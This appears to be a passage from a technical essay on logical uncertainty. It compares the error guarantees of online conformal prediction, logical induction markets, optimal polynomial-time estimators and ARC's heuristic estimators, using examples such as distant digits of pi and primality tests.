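The proof does not depend on how good the guesses are, so a reasoner that knows nothing about the answers can still have a long-run miss rate of 10 per cent. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a trivial method that outputs the set of all answers for the first 90 per cent of the questions and the empty set for the rest. Alternating between the two outputs can keep the miss rate close to 10 per cent throughout. For yes-or-no questions, this means saying "?" nine times, ruling out both answers once, and repeating the cycle. The method needs no feedback, so it would work even for the distant digits of pi.

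A reasoner can also guarantee an error rate by choosing its answer at random. When asked for a digit of pi, it picks one of the ten digits uniformly at random and answers "it isn't this one". The answer is wrong with probability exactly 1/10, whatever the true digit is. This worst-case guarantee is proved for every position, including 10^100, but the answer contains no information about the digit.

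A reasoner that chooses its own questions can keep its error rate low without giving vague answers. It can follow each hard question with nine easy ones, such as "is 14 even?", and its error rate will settle at 10 per cent or less no matter how it answers the hard ones. An error rate is therefore weak evidence of a reasoner's knowledge unless one also knows how specific its answers were and who chose the questions.

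Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose a measure that penalizes the trivial method. It adds up, over all questions, the gap between 1 − α and the probability that the set contains the right answer, given everything that happened before. With α = 0.1, the set of all answers has a gap of 10 percentage points and the empty set has a gap of 90, so the trivial method's average gap is 18 points, even though its long-run miss rate is perfect. A small average gap does guarantee an accurate long-run miss rate.

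Liang and colleagues must assume that the questions are independent, although the distribution may drift. For example, the questions could be random numbers that gradually get longer. Their algorithm keeps its current threshold as long as the recent misses look like chance, and recalibrates when they don't. If the total drift stays fixed while the number of questions T grows, the average gap shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), and they prove that no method of the same general type can do much better.

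Another way to rule out trivial methods is to compare a method's thresholds with the best single threshold in hindsight. Each threshold incurs a loss that grows with its distance from the ideal one for that question, and the method's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single threshold. If the ideal threshold is always the same, the trivial method's regret grows in proportion to T. But *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) notes that low regret alone isn't enough either. Suppose the ideal threshold is always 5, and a method chooses 5 − 1/t for question t. Its total loss grows only as ln T, so its average loss tends to zero, but all its sets miss the correct answer.

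*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) examines which stronger kind of regret would guarantee the miss rate. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* gives one answer, which is to calculate regret from the slope of the loss at the chosen threshold. The slope is α after a hit and α − 1 after a miss, so the slopes add up to αT minus the number of misses. A method that keeps this regret low must therefore keep the number of misses near αT.

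### What a tight long-run guarantee costs

A method that guarantees its error rate on every sequence of questions may have to give less informative answers. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, studies methods that answer with intervals and aim to keep them short. If the questions come in random order, a method can get arbitrarily close to the target miss rate with intervals that are, on average, no longer than the best fixed interval. If the questions can come in any order, every method whose intervals are within a given factor of that length will miss several times more often than the target allows on some sequences. The size of this excess depends on the factor and on the range of interval lengths in the problem.

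Gui and colleagues measure a different drawback, which arises when the questions turn out to be random. Over 250,000 questions, an ideal predictor with a miss probability of exactly 10 per cent on each would miss about 25,000, give or take 150. A long-run guarantee might allow the number of misses to differ from αT, here 25,000, by at most ½ · T^(1−β). The limit is about 3,000 for β = 0.3, which the ideal predictor will almost never reach, but about 21 for β = 0.7, so the ideal predictor would soon break the guarantee by chance.

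They count the questions on which a method hits and the ideal predictor misses, or the reverse, and prove that the smallest possible count grows differently below and above β = 1/2. Up to β = 1/2, it grows as √T, which is unavoidable when the distribution has to be learned from examples. Above that, it grows as T^β. For every β between 0 and 1, adaptive conformal inference, with step sizes chosen to give the same guarantee, has a count that grows faster, as T^((1+β)/2). In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 questions each, its count rose faster than the best method's at all three values of β they compared.

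The best method outputs ordinary conformal sets except in two cases. If one more miss would break the upper limit on errors, it outputs the set of all answers. If one more hit would break the lower limit, it outputs the empty set. So if a reasoner has a tight guarantee and has been right unusually often, it must give an answer it knows is wrong, even if it has a good one.

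## Do the credences of logical induction come with error rates?

A method can hit a target error rate by adjusting its answers, even without any information about the questions. Logical induction instead revises its credences as proofs arrive, so that no fast betting strategy can keep profiting from its mistakes. It has several theorems that resemble statements about error rates, and these describe only what happens in the limit.

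### Why coherence in the limit is not enough

Earlier researchers often started with a coherent probability distribution over complete theories, which settle every sentence. They then looked for a computable method whose credences approach that ideal distribution as computing time grows. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, an algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 is such a method. Marcus Hutter and others proposed a more attractive distribution in 2013, but Demski and Will Sawin proved that no computable method approximates it.

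Approaching the right credences eventually is a weak requirement. A reasoner could meet it for every sentence that the axioms prove or refute by giving all sentences credence 0, searching through all proofs, and raising a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. But it would treat each theorem as certainly false until it found a proof, and it would never become coherent about a sentence that the axioms leave open, because that sentence and its negation would both stay at 0. Even a reasoner that is coherent in the limit could be certain both that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1, until it finishes running the program.

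### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, asked for credences that are sensible before a proof is found. If the answer to 25 per cent of similar questions has been "yes", and there is no better guide to the answer, the credence should be close to 0.25.

Their example uses Benford's law, under which the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Powers of 3 provably follow this law, so about 30.1 per cent of them begin with a 1. The example takes a very fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first term is 27, the second is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s. Probably nobody will ever find the first digit of the third term, and the sensible credence that it is a 1 seems to be log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. A program passes the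 *Benford test* if, within a set time limit, its credences that successive terms begin with a 1 tend to this number.

A program that always prints 0.301 passes, so Garrabrant and colleagues also defined a general version. They call a set of sentences an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if a fast program can recognise its members, each member is provable or refutable, and no fast test can pick out a part of the set where the share of provable sentences is noticeably different from p. More exactly, if a test takes K bits to write down, the share among the first m sentences it picks must be within

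c · K · √(log log m) / √m

of p, for some constant c. A sequence of independent coin tosses would almost certainly meet this condition.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm searches for a reference class for each sentence. It tries short programs that define classes containing the sentence, and counts how often the settled members of each class are true. It also tries short programs that might split the class into parts with different shares of true sentences. It then bases its credence on a simple class that these programs fail to split in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the algorithm's credences tend to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p.

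The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it isn't designed to be coherent, even in the limit. The claim that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern is also a conjecture. The formula containing m limits how far the pattern can deviate from p, but the theorem doesn't limit how far the algorithm's credences can.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction combines learned frequencies with coherence in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market that opens once a day:

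1. On day n the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's credence.
2. A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
3. A *trader* is a program that writes down a strategy for buying and selling shares on day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy may depend on all prices so far, but the number of shares must change continuously as the prices change.
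4. To value a trader's holdings on day n, one considers every way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the published list. A trader *exploits* the market if its total gain, valued in all these ways on all days, never falls below some fixed loss but has no upper limit.

A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

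For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader is never down by more than $5. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000. Its gain keeps growing, so the prices violate the criterion.

Older arguments for coherence also rely on bets, but they let the opponent know any logical fact, so only a logically omniscient reasoner can avoid a sure loss. In logical induction, the opponent must find its bets in polynomial time.

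Garrabrant and colleagues construct such prices by listing all polynomial-time traders and combining them into one. The kth trader, with a budget of b dollars, gets a weight of 2^−(k+b). On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gain stays below $1. Since the combined trader could exploit the market if any single trader could, no single trader can.

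The search succeeds because strategies are continuous. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between. Without continuity, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so it would trade at every price.

### The theorems closest to error rates

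The theorems concern sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, where some program writes down φ_n in time polynomial in n. Writing a sentence down can be easy even when proving it is hard. The theorems describe the credence that φ_n receives on day n.

**Provability induction** is the property that P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 if every sentence in such a sequence is a theorem, and to 0 if every sentence is refutable. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves it for any single input, but may take an enormous time. For large enough n, the market still gives high credence on day n to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2".

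The proof uses a simple trader. If the price of φ_n on day n fell below 0.99 infinitely often, the trader could buy a share, wait until φ_n is proved, gain at least a cent and start again. It would never risk more than a dollar, and its gains would have no limit.

Suppose every sentence in the sequence is provable or refutable, and the share of true sentences tends to p in every infinite selection that a fast strategy can make, even one that uses the market's prices. Then P_n(φ_n), the credence on day n in the nth sentence, tends to p. For example, if extremely distant digits of pi are as unpredictable as they look, credences in "this digit is a 7" tend to 0.1 along a suitable sequence of positions. The credence about each individual digit later moves to 0 or 1. This theorem supports 0.1 as a policy for such digits, but it doesn't guarantee a credence of 0.1 for the digit at position 10^100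 on any particular day.

**Calibration.** Suppose again that every sentence is provable or refutable, and that P_n(φ_n) lies between a and b on infinitely many days. Then the running share of true sentences on those days comes arbitrarily close to the range from a to b infinitely often, and if the share converges, its limit is in that range.

A reasoner whose "80 per cent" sentences are true less than 80 per cent of the time can fake calibration by also giving 80 per cent to sentences it is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove **unbiasedness**. On any infinite sequence of days chosen by a rule that a fast strategy could follow, the average difference between the credence and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0.

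With good feedback, the average always converges. Good feedback requires choosing days far enough apart that a machine can settle each question by about the time the next one comes up. If settling the question of day m takes 2^m steps, the chosen days could be 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, but the next would be day 2^65,536.

### Turning the credences into answers

Suppose a reasoner answers "yes" to φ_n if its credence on day n is above 0.99, "no" if it is below 0.01, and "?" otherwise. Calibration seems to give an error rate for the "yes" answers. If the share of errors among them converges, it should converge to at most 1 per cent.

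The theorem uses a soft threshold, so it doesn't quite imply this. With a margin of 0.001, a credence of 0.991 or more counts fully, 0.9905 counts as half, and 0.99 doesn't count at all. The difference matters for sentences about the market itself. Let φ_n be the sentence "the credence in this sentence on day n is below 0.99". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the credences in such sentences tend to 0.99. But the reasoner says "yes" to φ_n only when its credence is above 0.99, which makes φ_n false, so every "yes" it gives to these sentences is wrong.

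The reasoner can avoid this by randomizing some of its answers. When its credence is between 0.99 and 0.991, it says "yes" with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 across that range. With probability 1, the long-run share of errors among its "yes" answers then matches the share in the theorem. It will say "yes" to only finitely many of the self-referential sentences, because giving infinitely many wrong answers and no right ones would contradict calibration.

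The table shows how the answers turn out for several kinds of sequence. The last three rows assume that the digits involved are unpredictable.

| Questions | Answers from some day on | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| All provable | "yes" | finitely many in total |
| All refutable | "no" | finitely many in total |
| "This distant digit of pi is a 7" | "?" | finitely many in total |
| "These three distant digits of pi aren't all 7s" | "yes" | 0.1 per cent in the long run |
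| The same, but with ever longer runs of questions about the same three digits | "yes" | no settled rate |

The last row adapts an example from Garrabrant and colleagues. The questions come in runs of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each run concerns a different group of three digits, and all the questions in a run have the same answer. About one run in a thousand consists of false sentences, and by the end of such a run about 90 per cent of the answers so far are wrong. The share of errors then falls until the next false run. The credences of about 0.999 are reasonable throughout, because the reasoner cannot predict which runs will be false.

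If the reasoner counts only widely spaced questions that meet the feedback condition, its error rate can't keep swinging like this. If it uses the soft threshold and keeps saying "yes" to some of these questions, the share of those answers that are wrong eventually stays below any given figure above 1 per cent.

### What follows for the first million questions

The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about accuracy on any finite stretch of questions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. We can therefore take any logical inductor and change its credences for the first million questions, giving 1 to each false sentence and 0 to each true one. The prices remain computable because the changes fit in a table with a million entries. The altered market is still a logical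 inductor, but it gets all million questions wrong. Even if it makes no mistakes after that, its error rate doesn't fall to 1 per cent until question 100 million.

Adaptive conformal inference gives a stronger guarantee than logical induction. Its limit on misses holds after any number of questions, so anyone can calculate how many questions it takes for the limit to become useful.

Suppose a logical inductor has answered "yes" 4,000 times, each time with a credence above 0.99. Summing one minus each credence gives fewer than 40 expected errors. This expectation comes from the reasoner's own credences, and no theorem connects it to the actual number of errors among those answers. The credences may also be inconsistent with each other. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market whose prices don't yet respect the logic of "and" for two sentences, A and B. On day 17, it might give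 credence 0.12 to "A and B" but only 0.01 to B.

### Why no computable rate of convergence exists

One might hope to repair this with a formula for how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can cover all theorems. Suppose f(φ, ε) were such a formula, so that if φ is provable, its credence stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε). A machine could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once:

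1. It looks for a proof of φ. If it finds one, it answers "provable".
2. It looks for a whole number b and a day n after f(φ, 1/b) on which the credence in φ is 1 − 1/b or less. If it finds them, it answers "not provable".

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If φ isn't provable, the first search never succeeds, but the second does, because the credence in φ can't tend to 1. If it did, a trader could bet against φ at better and better odds, risking 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, for a total of at most a dollar. Without a proof of φ, each bet could still win at least 50 cents, so the trader's possible gains would be unlimited.

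The machine would therefore decide which sentences are provable, which no machine can do for a consistent theory that can describe computations. The argument applies to every logical inductor, however much computing power it uses. It also applies to provability induction, because a sequence may repeat the same theorem every day. So no program can take the description of an arbitrary sequence of theorems and calculate the day after which all the answers are "yes".

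"Logical Induction" acknowledges that its algorithm is "ultimately impractical". It leaves the running time unspecified because that depends on how one lists the traders and the candidate prices. The algorithm searches for prices by brute force. For each candidate, it checks every way of marking that day's traded sentences true or false, which for 100 sentences means more than 10^30 combinations.

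The market uses so much computation that "outpacing deduction" is less impressive than it sounds. The market runs ahead of its own deductive process, which may be very slow. An ordinary proof search given as many steps as the market uses might settle many of the same questions outright. Provability induction is still a substantive result, because it holds however long the proofs are, even when no search with the market's resources would find them in time. But without a running time or a rate of convergence, nobody can say when the market becomes worth running.

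*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account of the criterion and refers to the earlier paper for proofs. It again states convergence as a limit without a rate. It describes the way the algorithm updates its credences as "not very transparent", and leaves open whether a more principled account of individual updates is possible.

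### Asking only questions that will be settled

One response to the missing rates is to ask only questions that are sure to be settled by a known day. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to these questions, because it relies on sentences that might never be proved.

For such questions, the construction does contain a computable limit on certain mistakes. The combined trader gains less than $1 in total, and the weighted losses of the traders inside it add up to at most $2. A trader at position k in the list that never risks more than b dollars has weight 2^−(k+b), so from day k on it can never be more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars ahead.

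Suppose that every sentence in a sequence is a theorem and that its proof appears the next day. Consider a trader that buys a full share whenever the price is 0.98 or less, a part of a share between 0.98 and 0.99, and nothing above that. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so a budget of $1 is enough. Each full share earns at least 2 cents. From day k on, the credence can therefore be 0.98 or less on fewer than

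3 · 2^(k+1) / 0.02 = 300 · 2^k

days. If this trader comes first in the list, that is fewer than 600 days. If it comes thousandth, the limit is above 10^303. Even a short program can have an enormous position number, because the list must eventually include every polynomial-time trader.

The order of the list therefore acts as a prior. A designer who knows which patterns will matter can put the matching traders first and get a useful limit, much like a learner that starts with a short list of candidate rules. For patterns nobody thought of, the limit exists but has no practical value. The limit also applies only to the number of mistakes, not to when they happen, so the last one could come at any time.

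Slow proofs weaken the result further. If the proof of φ_n appears only on day 2^n, a trader that buys a share on day 1,000 and waits for the proof can't buy another until day 2^1000. The limit on its purchases then barely constrains the prices in between. The restriction to resolvable questions gives its best bounds when proofs arrive quickly, but that is when a credence is least needed, because a reasoner whose proofs arrive the next day could just wait for them.

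### Randomised tests in a market without coins

Randomised primality tests pose a challenge to this theory, because the traders in a logical inductor are deterministic and can't toss coins.

The market can handle primality without the randomised test. A deterministic polynomial-time test has been known since 2002, and one of the traders in the list uses it. If φ_n is "N_n is prime", and a program can write down N_n in polynomial time, that trader can work out the answer by day n. Provability induction then applies to whichever of φ_n and its negation is true, so the credences tend to the right answers. This was also true before 2002, because the list contains every polynomial-time trader, including those that use methods nobody has discovered.

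Polynomial identity testing is a better challenge, because nobody knows a deterministic polynomial-time method for it in general. One reply is that a logical inductor can still learn from deterministic versions of the test that use pseudorandom numbers. If such a version errs on only finitely many questions in a sequence, a trader can bet on its answers, and the inductor's credences must tend to the truth. If the answer "identical" is wrong for an unpredictable 2 per cent of the pairs that receive it, the inductor's credences that those pairs are identical tend to 0.98.

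The reply explains how a reasoner could come to trust a test. It even supplies a credence in the individual sentence, which an error bound doesn't. But the market doesn't derive this credence from the theorem behind the test. The market does come to assign high credence to the theorem's instances, because "at most a quarter of the bases mislead the Miller–Rabin test about n" is provable for each composite n. Getting from there to a credence that a particular pseudorandom base isn't misleading requires treating that base as typical, and traders profit from doing so only if it has worked on similar questions before.

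The two approaches therefore differ most when an adversary chooses the questions. Suppose the adversary knows the pseudorandom generator and uses a fast program to produce questions that the copy gets wrong. As proofs reveal the mistakes, other traders can profit by betting against the copy, and the market eventually stops relying on it for these questions, but there is no limit on how many mistakes come first. With real coins that the adversary can't predict, the worst-case guarantee covers even the first question.

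The traders could instead toss real coins. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a market that receives a random bit each day, but they don't develop the idea. Suppose the traders had enough fresh tosses on day n to bring a test's error probability down to 4^−n, on questions fixed independently of the tosses. The expected number of errors over all days would be at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. With probability 1 the test would then make only finitely many errors, and a trader could bet on its answers. If the criterion still held with random bits, the market's prices would come to match the test's answers. On day 10 the test's error probability would be below one in a million, but the market's prices might not match its answers yet.

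## Can credences be judged by their average error?

Logical induction sets no limit on how far its credences can be from the truth over the first million questions. A more direct approach is to score each credence against the truth and judge a method by its average score. The usual score for a credence p is its *squared error*, which is (1 − p)² if the sentence is true and p² if it is false, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the sentence is true and 0.81 if it is false.

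Suppose a reasoner can't tell the sentences in some group apart, so it gives them all the same credence p. If a share y of them are true, the average squared error is

y(1 − p)² + (1 − y)p² = (p − y)² + y(1 − y).

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = y. Scores with this property are called *proper*. MacFie argues that they measure the same thing as fair bets, even for a reasoner with limited computing power, because in both cases the only hard part of the decision is answering the question.

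### Why credences need a distribution of questions

MacFie notes that under worst-case scoring, a credence of 1/2 in everything is optimal unless the reasoner can solve the problem exactly. Always saying 1/2 gives a squared error of 1/4 on every question. A deterministic method with a lower worst-case error must give every true sentence a credence above 1/2 and every false one a credence below 1/2, so rounding its credences would answer every question correctly. For distant digits of pi, worst-case scoring therefore ranks a credence of 0.5 in "the digit is 7" above one of 0.1, which has a squared error of 0.81 whenever the digit is a 7.

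Randomising helps only with questions that already have a bounded-error method. For example, a reasoner can run one round of Miller–Rabin and give "N is prime" a credence of 2/3 if N passes and 0 if it fails. The squared error is then 1/9 for a prime and at most 1/4 · 4/9 = 1/9 on average for a composite, so it is below 1/4 in both cases. Conversely, if a randomised method's expected squared error is below 1/4 by some fixed margin on every question, its expected credence is on the correct side of 1/2 by a fixed margin too. Averaging enough runs and rounding then gives a bounded-error answer.

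MacFie therefore suggests scoring credences over a distribution that reflects the questions people actually face. The best credence in a sentence then depends on which class of questions the sentence is assigned to, and he counts the choice of class as one source of subjectivity.

### The best estimate a fast program can make

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, develops average scoring into a theory. It starts with a friend who sees the licence plate 7614829, bets that the number is composite, and offers odds of 10 to 1. About one number in 16 of this size is prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to about 24 per cent, so the bet looks good. (It loses, because the number is 271 · 28,099.)

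A *distributional estimation problem* consists of a probability distribution over questions for each size k, and a function f that gives the true answer to each question. For sentences, f(x) is 1 or 0. An estimator P is a polynomial-time program that reads a question x and outputs a number P(x), and its error at size k is the average of (P(x) − f(x))² over questions of that size. P is *optimal* if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

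error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k).

In the strictest version, the slack ε(k) must shrink faster than 1/k^c for every constant c. Some slack is necessary because a rival can always store the answers to finitely many questions in a table. The definition therefore gives no guarantee for any particular size, as with logical induction.

The definition is modelled on a fact about ordinary probability. If an observer sees only part of the data, the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error of all estimates based on what she has seen. Kosoy replaces "based on what she has seen" with "computable by a fast program". The licence plate is not strictly an example, because a polynomial-time program can test primality. The definition would cover it only if the reasoner were limited to a narrower class of programs.

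### Errors that no fast program can predict

Let S be any fast program that outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each question, and let c be the average of (P(x) − f(x)) · S(x). Optimality is nearly equivalent to c being close to zero for every such S, a condition that Kosoy compares to a right angle in geometry. If c isn't zero, S partly predicts P's errors, and subtracting cS from P lowers its error by at least c². So if no rival beats P by more than ε, c can't exceed √ε in size.

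In the other direction, the error of any rival Q equals

error of P + average of (Q − P)² + 2 · average of (Q − P)(P − f).

A fast program can compute Q − P. If no fast program predicts P's errors, the last term is close to zero and Q can't do noticeably better than P. The first direction needs the extra assumption that the programs receive a few bits of *advice*, chosen separately for each k, because the size of the best correction may change with k.

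Calibration follows from the same argument. Suppose the questions on which P's credence lies between a and b make up a share α of all questions. If the share of true sentences among them were outside that range by g, shifting those credences by g in that direction would lower the error by at least αg². So g is at most √(ε/α). If ε is one in a million and α is 1 per cent, g is at most 0.01.

Optimal estimates also combine much as probabilities do. Adding the estimates for two incompatible sentences gives an optimal estimate for "one or the other". Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate for A among the questions where B is true, provided B isn't too rare. When it is hard enough to tell that B is false, this ratio has a well-defined value even for questions where B is false. This partly answers Bloom and Demski's worry that a false statement about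 a digit's parity entails everything, because a reasoner that can't detect the falsehood can still have sensible credences conditional on it.

### Optimal and accurate are different things

An optimal estimator can have a large error, and one with a small error can be far from optimal.

| Question | Estimate | Average squared error | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this random 200-digit number prime? | always 1/460 | 0.002 | no, a fast test brings it to 0 |
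| Is this random distant digit of pi a 7? | always 0.1 | 0.09 | yes, if no fast program predicts the digits |
| Is this hidden parity odd? | always 1/2 | 0.25 | yes, if the function hiding it is one-way |

The last row is Kosoy's own example. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone picks a random string x of 0s and 1s, applies a one-way function to it, and publishes the result with a random list of positions. The question is whether x has an odd number of 1s at those positions. If the function never maps two strings to the same result, always answering 1/2 is optimal. A reasoner with this estimator knows that no feasible method does noticeably better, but its answers are no better than coin tosses. The optimality depends on the conjecture that one-way functions exist, and a proof of that would also prove that P differs from NP.

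### When an optimal estimator exists

To prove that a particular estimator is optimal, we have to prove that no fast estimator does better, and we usually can't. Kosoy has two general theorems that avoid this difficulty.

In the first, the estimator receives advice whose length grows only with the logarithm of the size and the time budget. An optimal estimator then exists for every distributional estimation problem, even an undecidable one. The advice is the best short program for that size and budget. Finding it may require enormous computation or be impossible for any algorithm.

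The second theorem needs no advice, but does need a *sampler*, a fast program that generates random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, a program can multiply two random primes and generate the question of whether the product's smaller prime factor ends in 3. It doesn't have to factor the product to get the answer, because it started with the factors. A sampler thus supplies practice questions as hard as the real ones, whereas a reasoner that had to work out the answers itself would be limited to questions it can solve. Nobody knows how to build a sampler for distant digits of pi.

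The estimator uses the sampler as follows, with a budget of t steps for each run of a program:

1. It generates l⁴ practice questions, where l is about log₂ t.
2. It runs every program of up to l bits on all of them.
3. It picks the program with the smallest average squared error and runs it on the real question.

For a budget of a million steps, l is 19. To find the best program of at most 19 bits, the estimator would run about a million programs on 130,321 questions, taking up to 10^17 steps.

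Both theorems also use a much looser kind of slack. If we divide the excess error at each budget t by t · log₂ t and add up the results over all budgets, the sum only has to stay below a limit that depends on the size of the questions. An excess of 0.01 at every budget up to 10^361,000 steps would add just 0.1 to this sum.

Without advice or a sampler, an optimal estimator may not exist. Suppose there is only one question of each size k, "is the digit of pi at position 10^k a 7?" At every size, either the estimator that always outputs 1 or the one that always outputs 0 has no error. An optimal estimator must nearly match both, so its error must shrink to zero. If no fast program can achieve that, no optimal estimator exists. Always outputting 0.1 isn't optimal, because its error is 0.01 higher than that of always outputting 0 whenever the digit isn't a 7. Justifying 0.1 requires putting many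 positions in each size class and drawing one at random.

### From squared error to an error rate

To turn credences into answers, a reasoner can say "yes" above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. A wrong answer means that the credence was at least 1/2 away from the truth, so its squared error was at least 1/4. If the expected squared error is η, the probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most

4η.

Kosoy uses this bound in a proof about when optimal estimators exist. It holds on average over the random draw of the question and any random choices the estimator makes.

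For η = 0.01, the bound is 4 per cent, and the true error rate can be anything from 0 to 4 per cent. A reasoner that gives 0.9 to every true sentence and 0.1 to every false one has η = 0.01 and never answers wrongly. One that is always certain, and right 99 per cent of the time, has the same η and an error rate of 1 per cent. In the worst case, the reasoner is exactly right on 96 per cent of sentences and gives 1/2 to the rest, all of which are true. It answers "no" to those, so its error rate is 4 per cent.

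For a random distant digit of pi, modelled as equally likely to be any of the ten digits, a credence of 0.1 in "the digit is 7" has

η = 0.1 · 0.81 + 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.09.

The bound on the error rate is 36 per cent, although the answer "no" is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Perfect calibration would narrow the gap, because the error rate after rounding would then lie between η and 2η, here between 9 and 18 per cent. But both the value η = 0.09 and the calibration depend on the unproved assumption about pi's digits.

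Abstaining makes a very small η more useful. Suppose the reasoner answers "?" whenever its credence is between 0.1 and 0.9. The squared error is then at least 0.81 for each wrong answer and at least 0.01 for each "?". With η = 0.0001, the reasoner answers wrongly on at most about 0.012 per cent of questions and abstains on at most 1 per cent. With η = 0.01, the bound allows it to abstain on every question.

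The reasoner still has to know η. If it can sample practice questions with their true answers, it can use them to estimate η, but it could just as easily use them to count the errors of its rounded answers directly, which avoids the factor of 4. An optimality theorem doesn't give the value of η, because it only compares the estimator with other estimators.

### Estimates that change as arguments arrive

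Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed another way to produce estimates, the *heuristic estimator*, in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). It is a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical expression and a list of formal arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. The arguments needn't amount to a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, continued the work in 2024 and hopes to apply it to neural networks.

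ARC's simplest example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no arguments, the estimate is 20 · 4.5 = 90. Learning that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and learning that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

The "presumption of independence" is the rule that an estimator treats quantities as unrelated until an argument connects them. Take a formula like the one in the sum-check example, with 200 variables and 1,000 three-variable clauses. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of 2^200 · (7/8)^1000, or about 164 satisfying assignments. This is exactly the average over random formulas of this shape, but it is wrong for nearly every one of them. Most have no satisfying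 assignments, and a few have so many that they raise the average to 164.

Mathematicians reason in a similar way about the digits of pi. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why they trust such unproved statements. ARC discusses his question and presents a related conjecture of its own from 2023, on which its research programme partly depends.

### What takes the place of an error bound

ARC asks for rules that the estimates should obey, rather than a limit on their errors. Two have lasted. The estimate for X + Y should equal the sum of the separate estimates, and if an argument proves that a value is at least 0, the estimate should be at least 0. Unreasonable estimators can still satisfy both rules, so ARC looked for a third: an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

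One version requires the estimator's current estimate to equal its current guess at what it will estimate after seeing more arguments. In the square-root example, the estimate after the first digit is 90.5, so the estimator's guess at its estimate after the second digit should also be 90.5. But a program could satisfy this rule by recognising questions about itself and treating them as a special case, without estimating anything else well.

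ARC then tried a version defined over a distribution of expressions. An estimator is *accurate* for a predictor X if the product of its error and X averages zero over the distribution. This is Kosoy's right-angle condition with a chosen list of predictors in place of all fast programs. Suppose Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3b has an average error of zero, but it isn't accurate for a because its error is correlated with a. Adding 2a to the estimate removes the error completely.

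In principle, linear regression always finds an accurate combination of several predictors. ARC showed that calculating the weights can be infeasible, even for the simple problem of estimating the expected product of n correlated normal variables. This expected product is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, so 20 variables give 654,729,075 terms. An argument may give a quick way to add up a large part of this sum, but finding the regression weights for two such parts is, in general, as hard as satisfiability. ARC conjectures that no other efficient method combines them accurately either, and doesn't know whether an approximate method exists.

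Estimating the permanent of a matrix leads to a different objection. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 10. ARC considers estimates based on the row sums (10.5), the column sums (12) and the total of all entries (12.5). Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 10.08. This combination is natural for matrices without negative entries, but it isn't accurate in ARC's sense over any natural distribution. Regression over random matrices with normally distributed entries gives an accurate combination, but that combination can be negative for a matrix with no negative entries. ARC therefore gave up on accuracy as the missing rule. In 2024 it had neither a satisfactory replacement nor an efficient estimator that met all its requirements.

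### Competing with random sampling

Random sampling comes with a proved error bound, but it works badly for rare events. Suppose a formula has 200 variables in ten separate blocks of 20, and exactly one assignment satisfies each block. Only one of the 2^200 assignments satisfies the whole formula, and random sampling will almost certainly miss it. A reasoner that notices the blocks can search each one separately, which takes about ten million checks, and multiply the fractions of assignments that satisfy each block. The result is exact because the blocks share no variables. If they shared some, multiplying would only give an estimate, and the true fraction could be zero.

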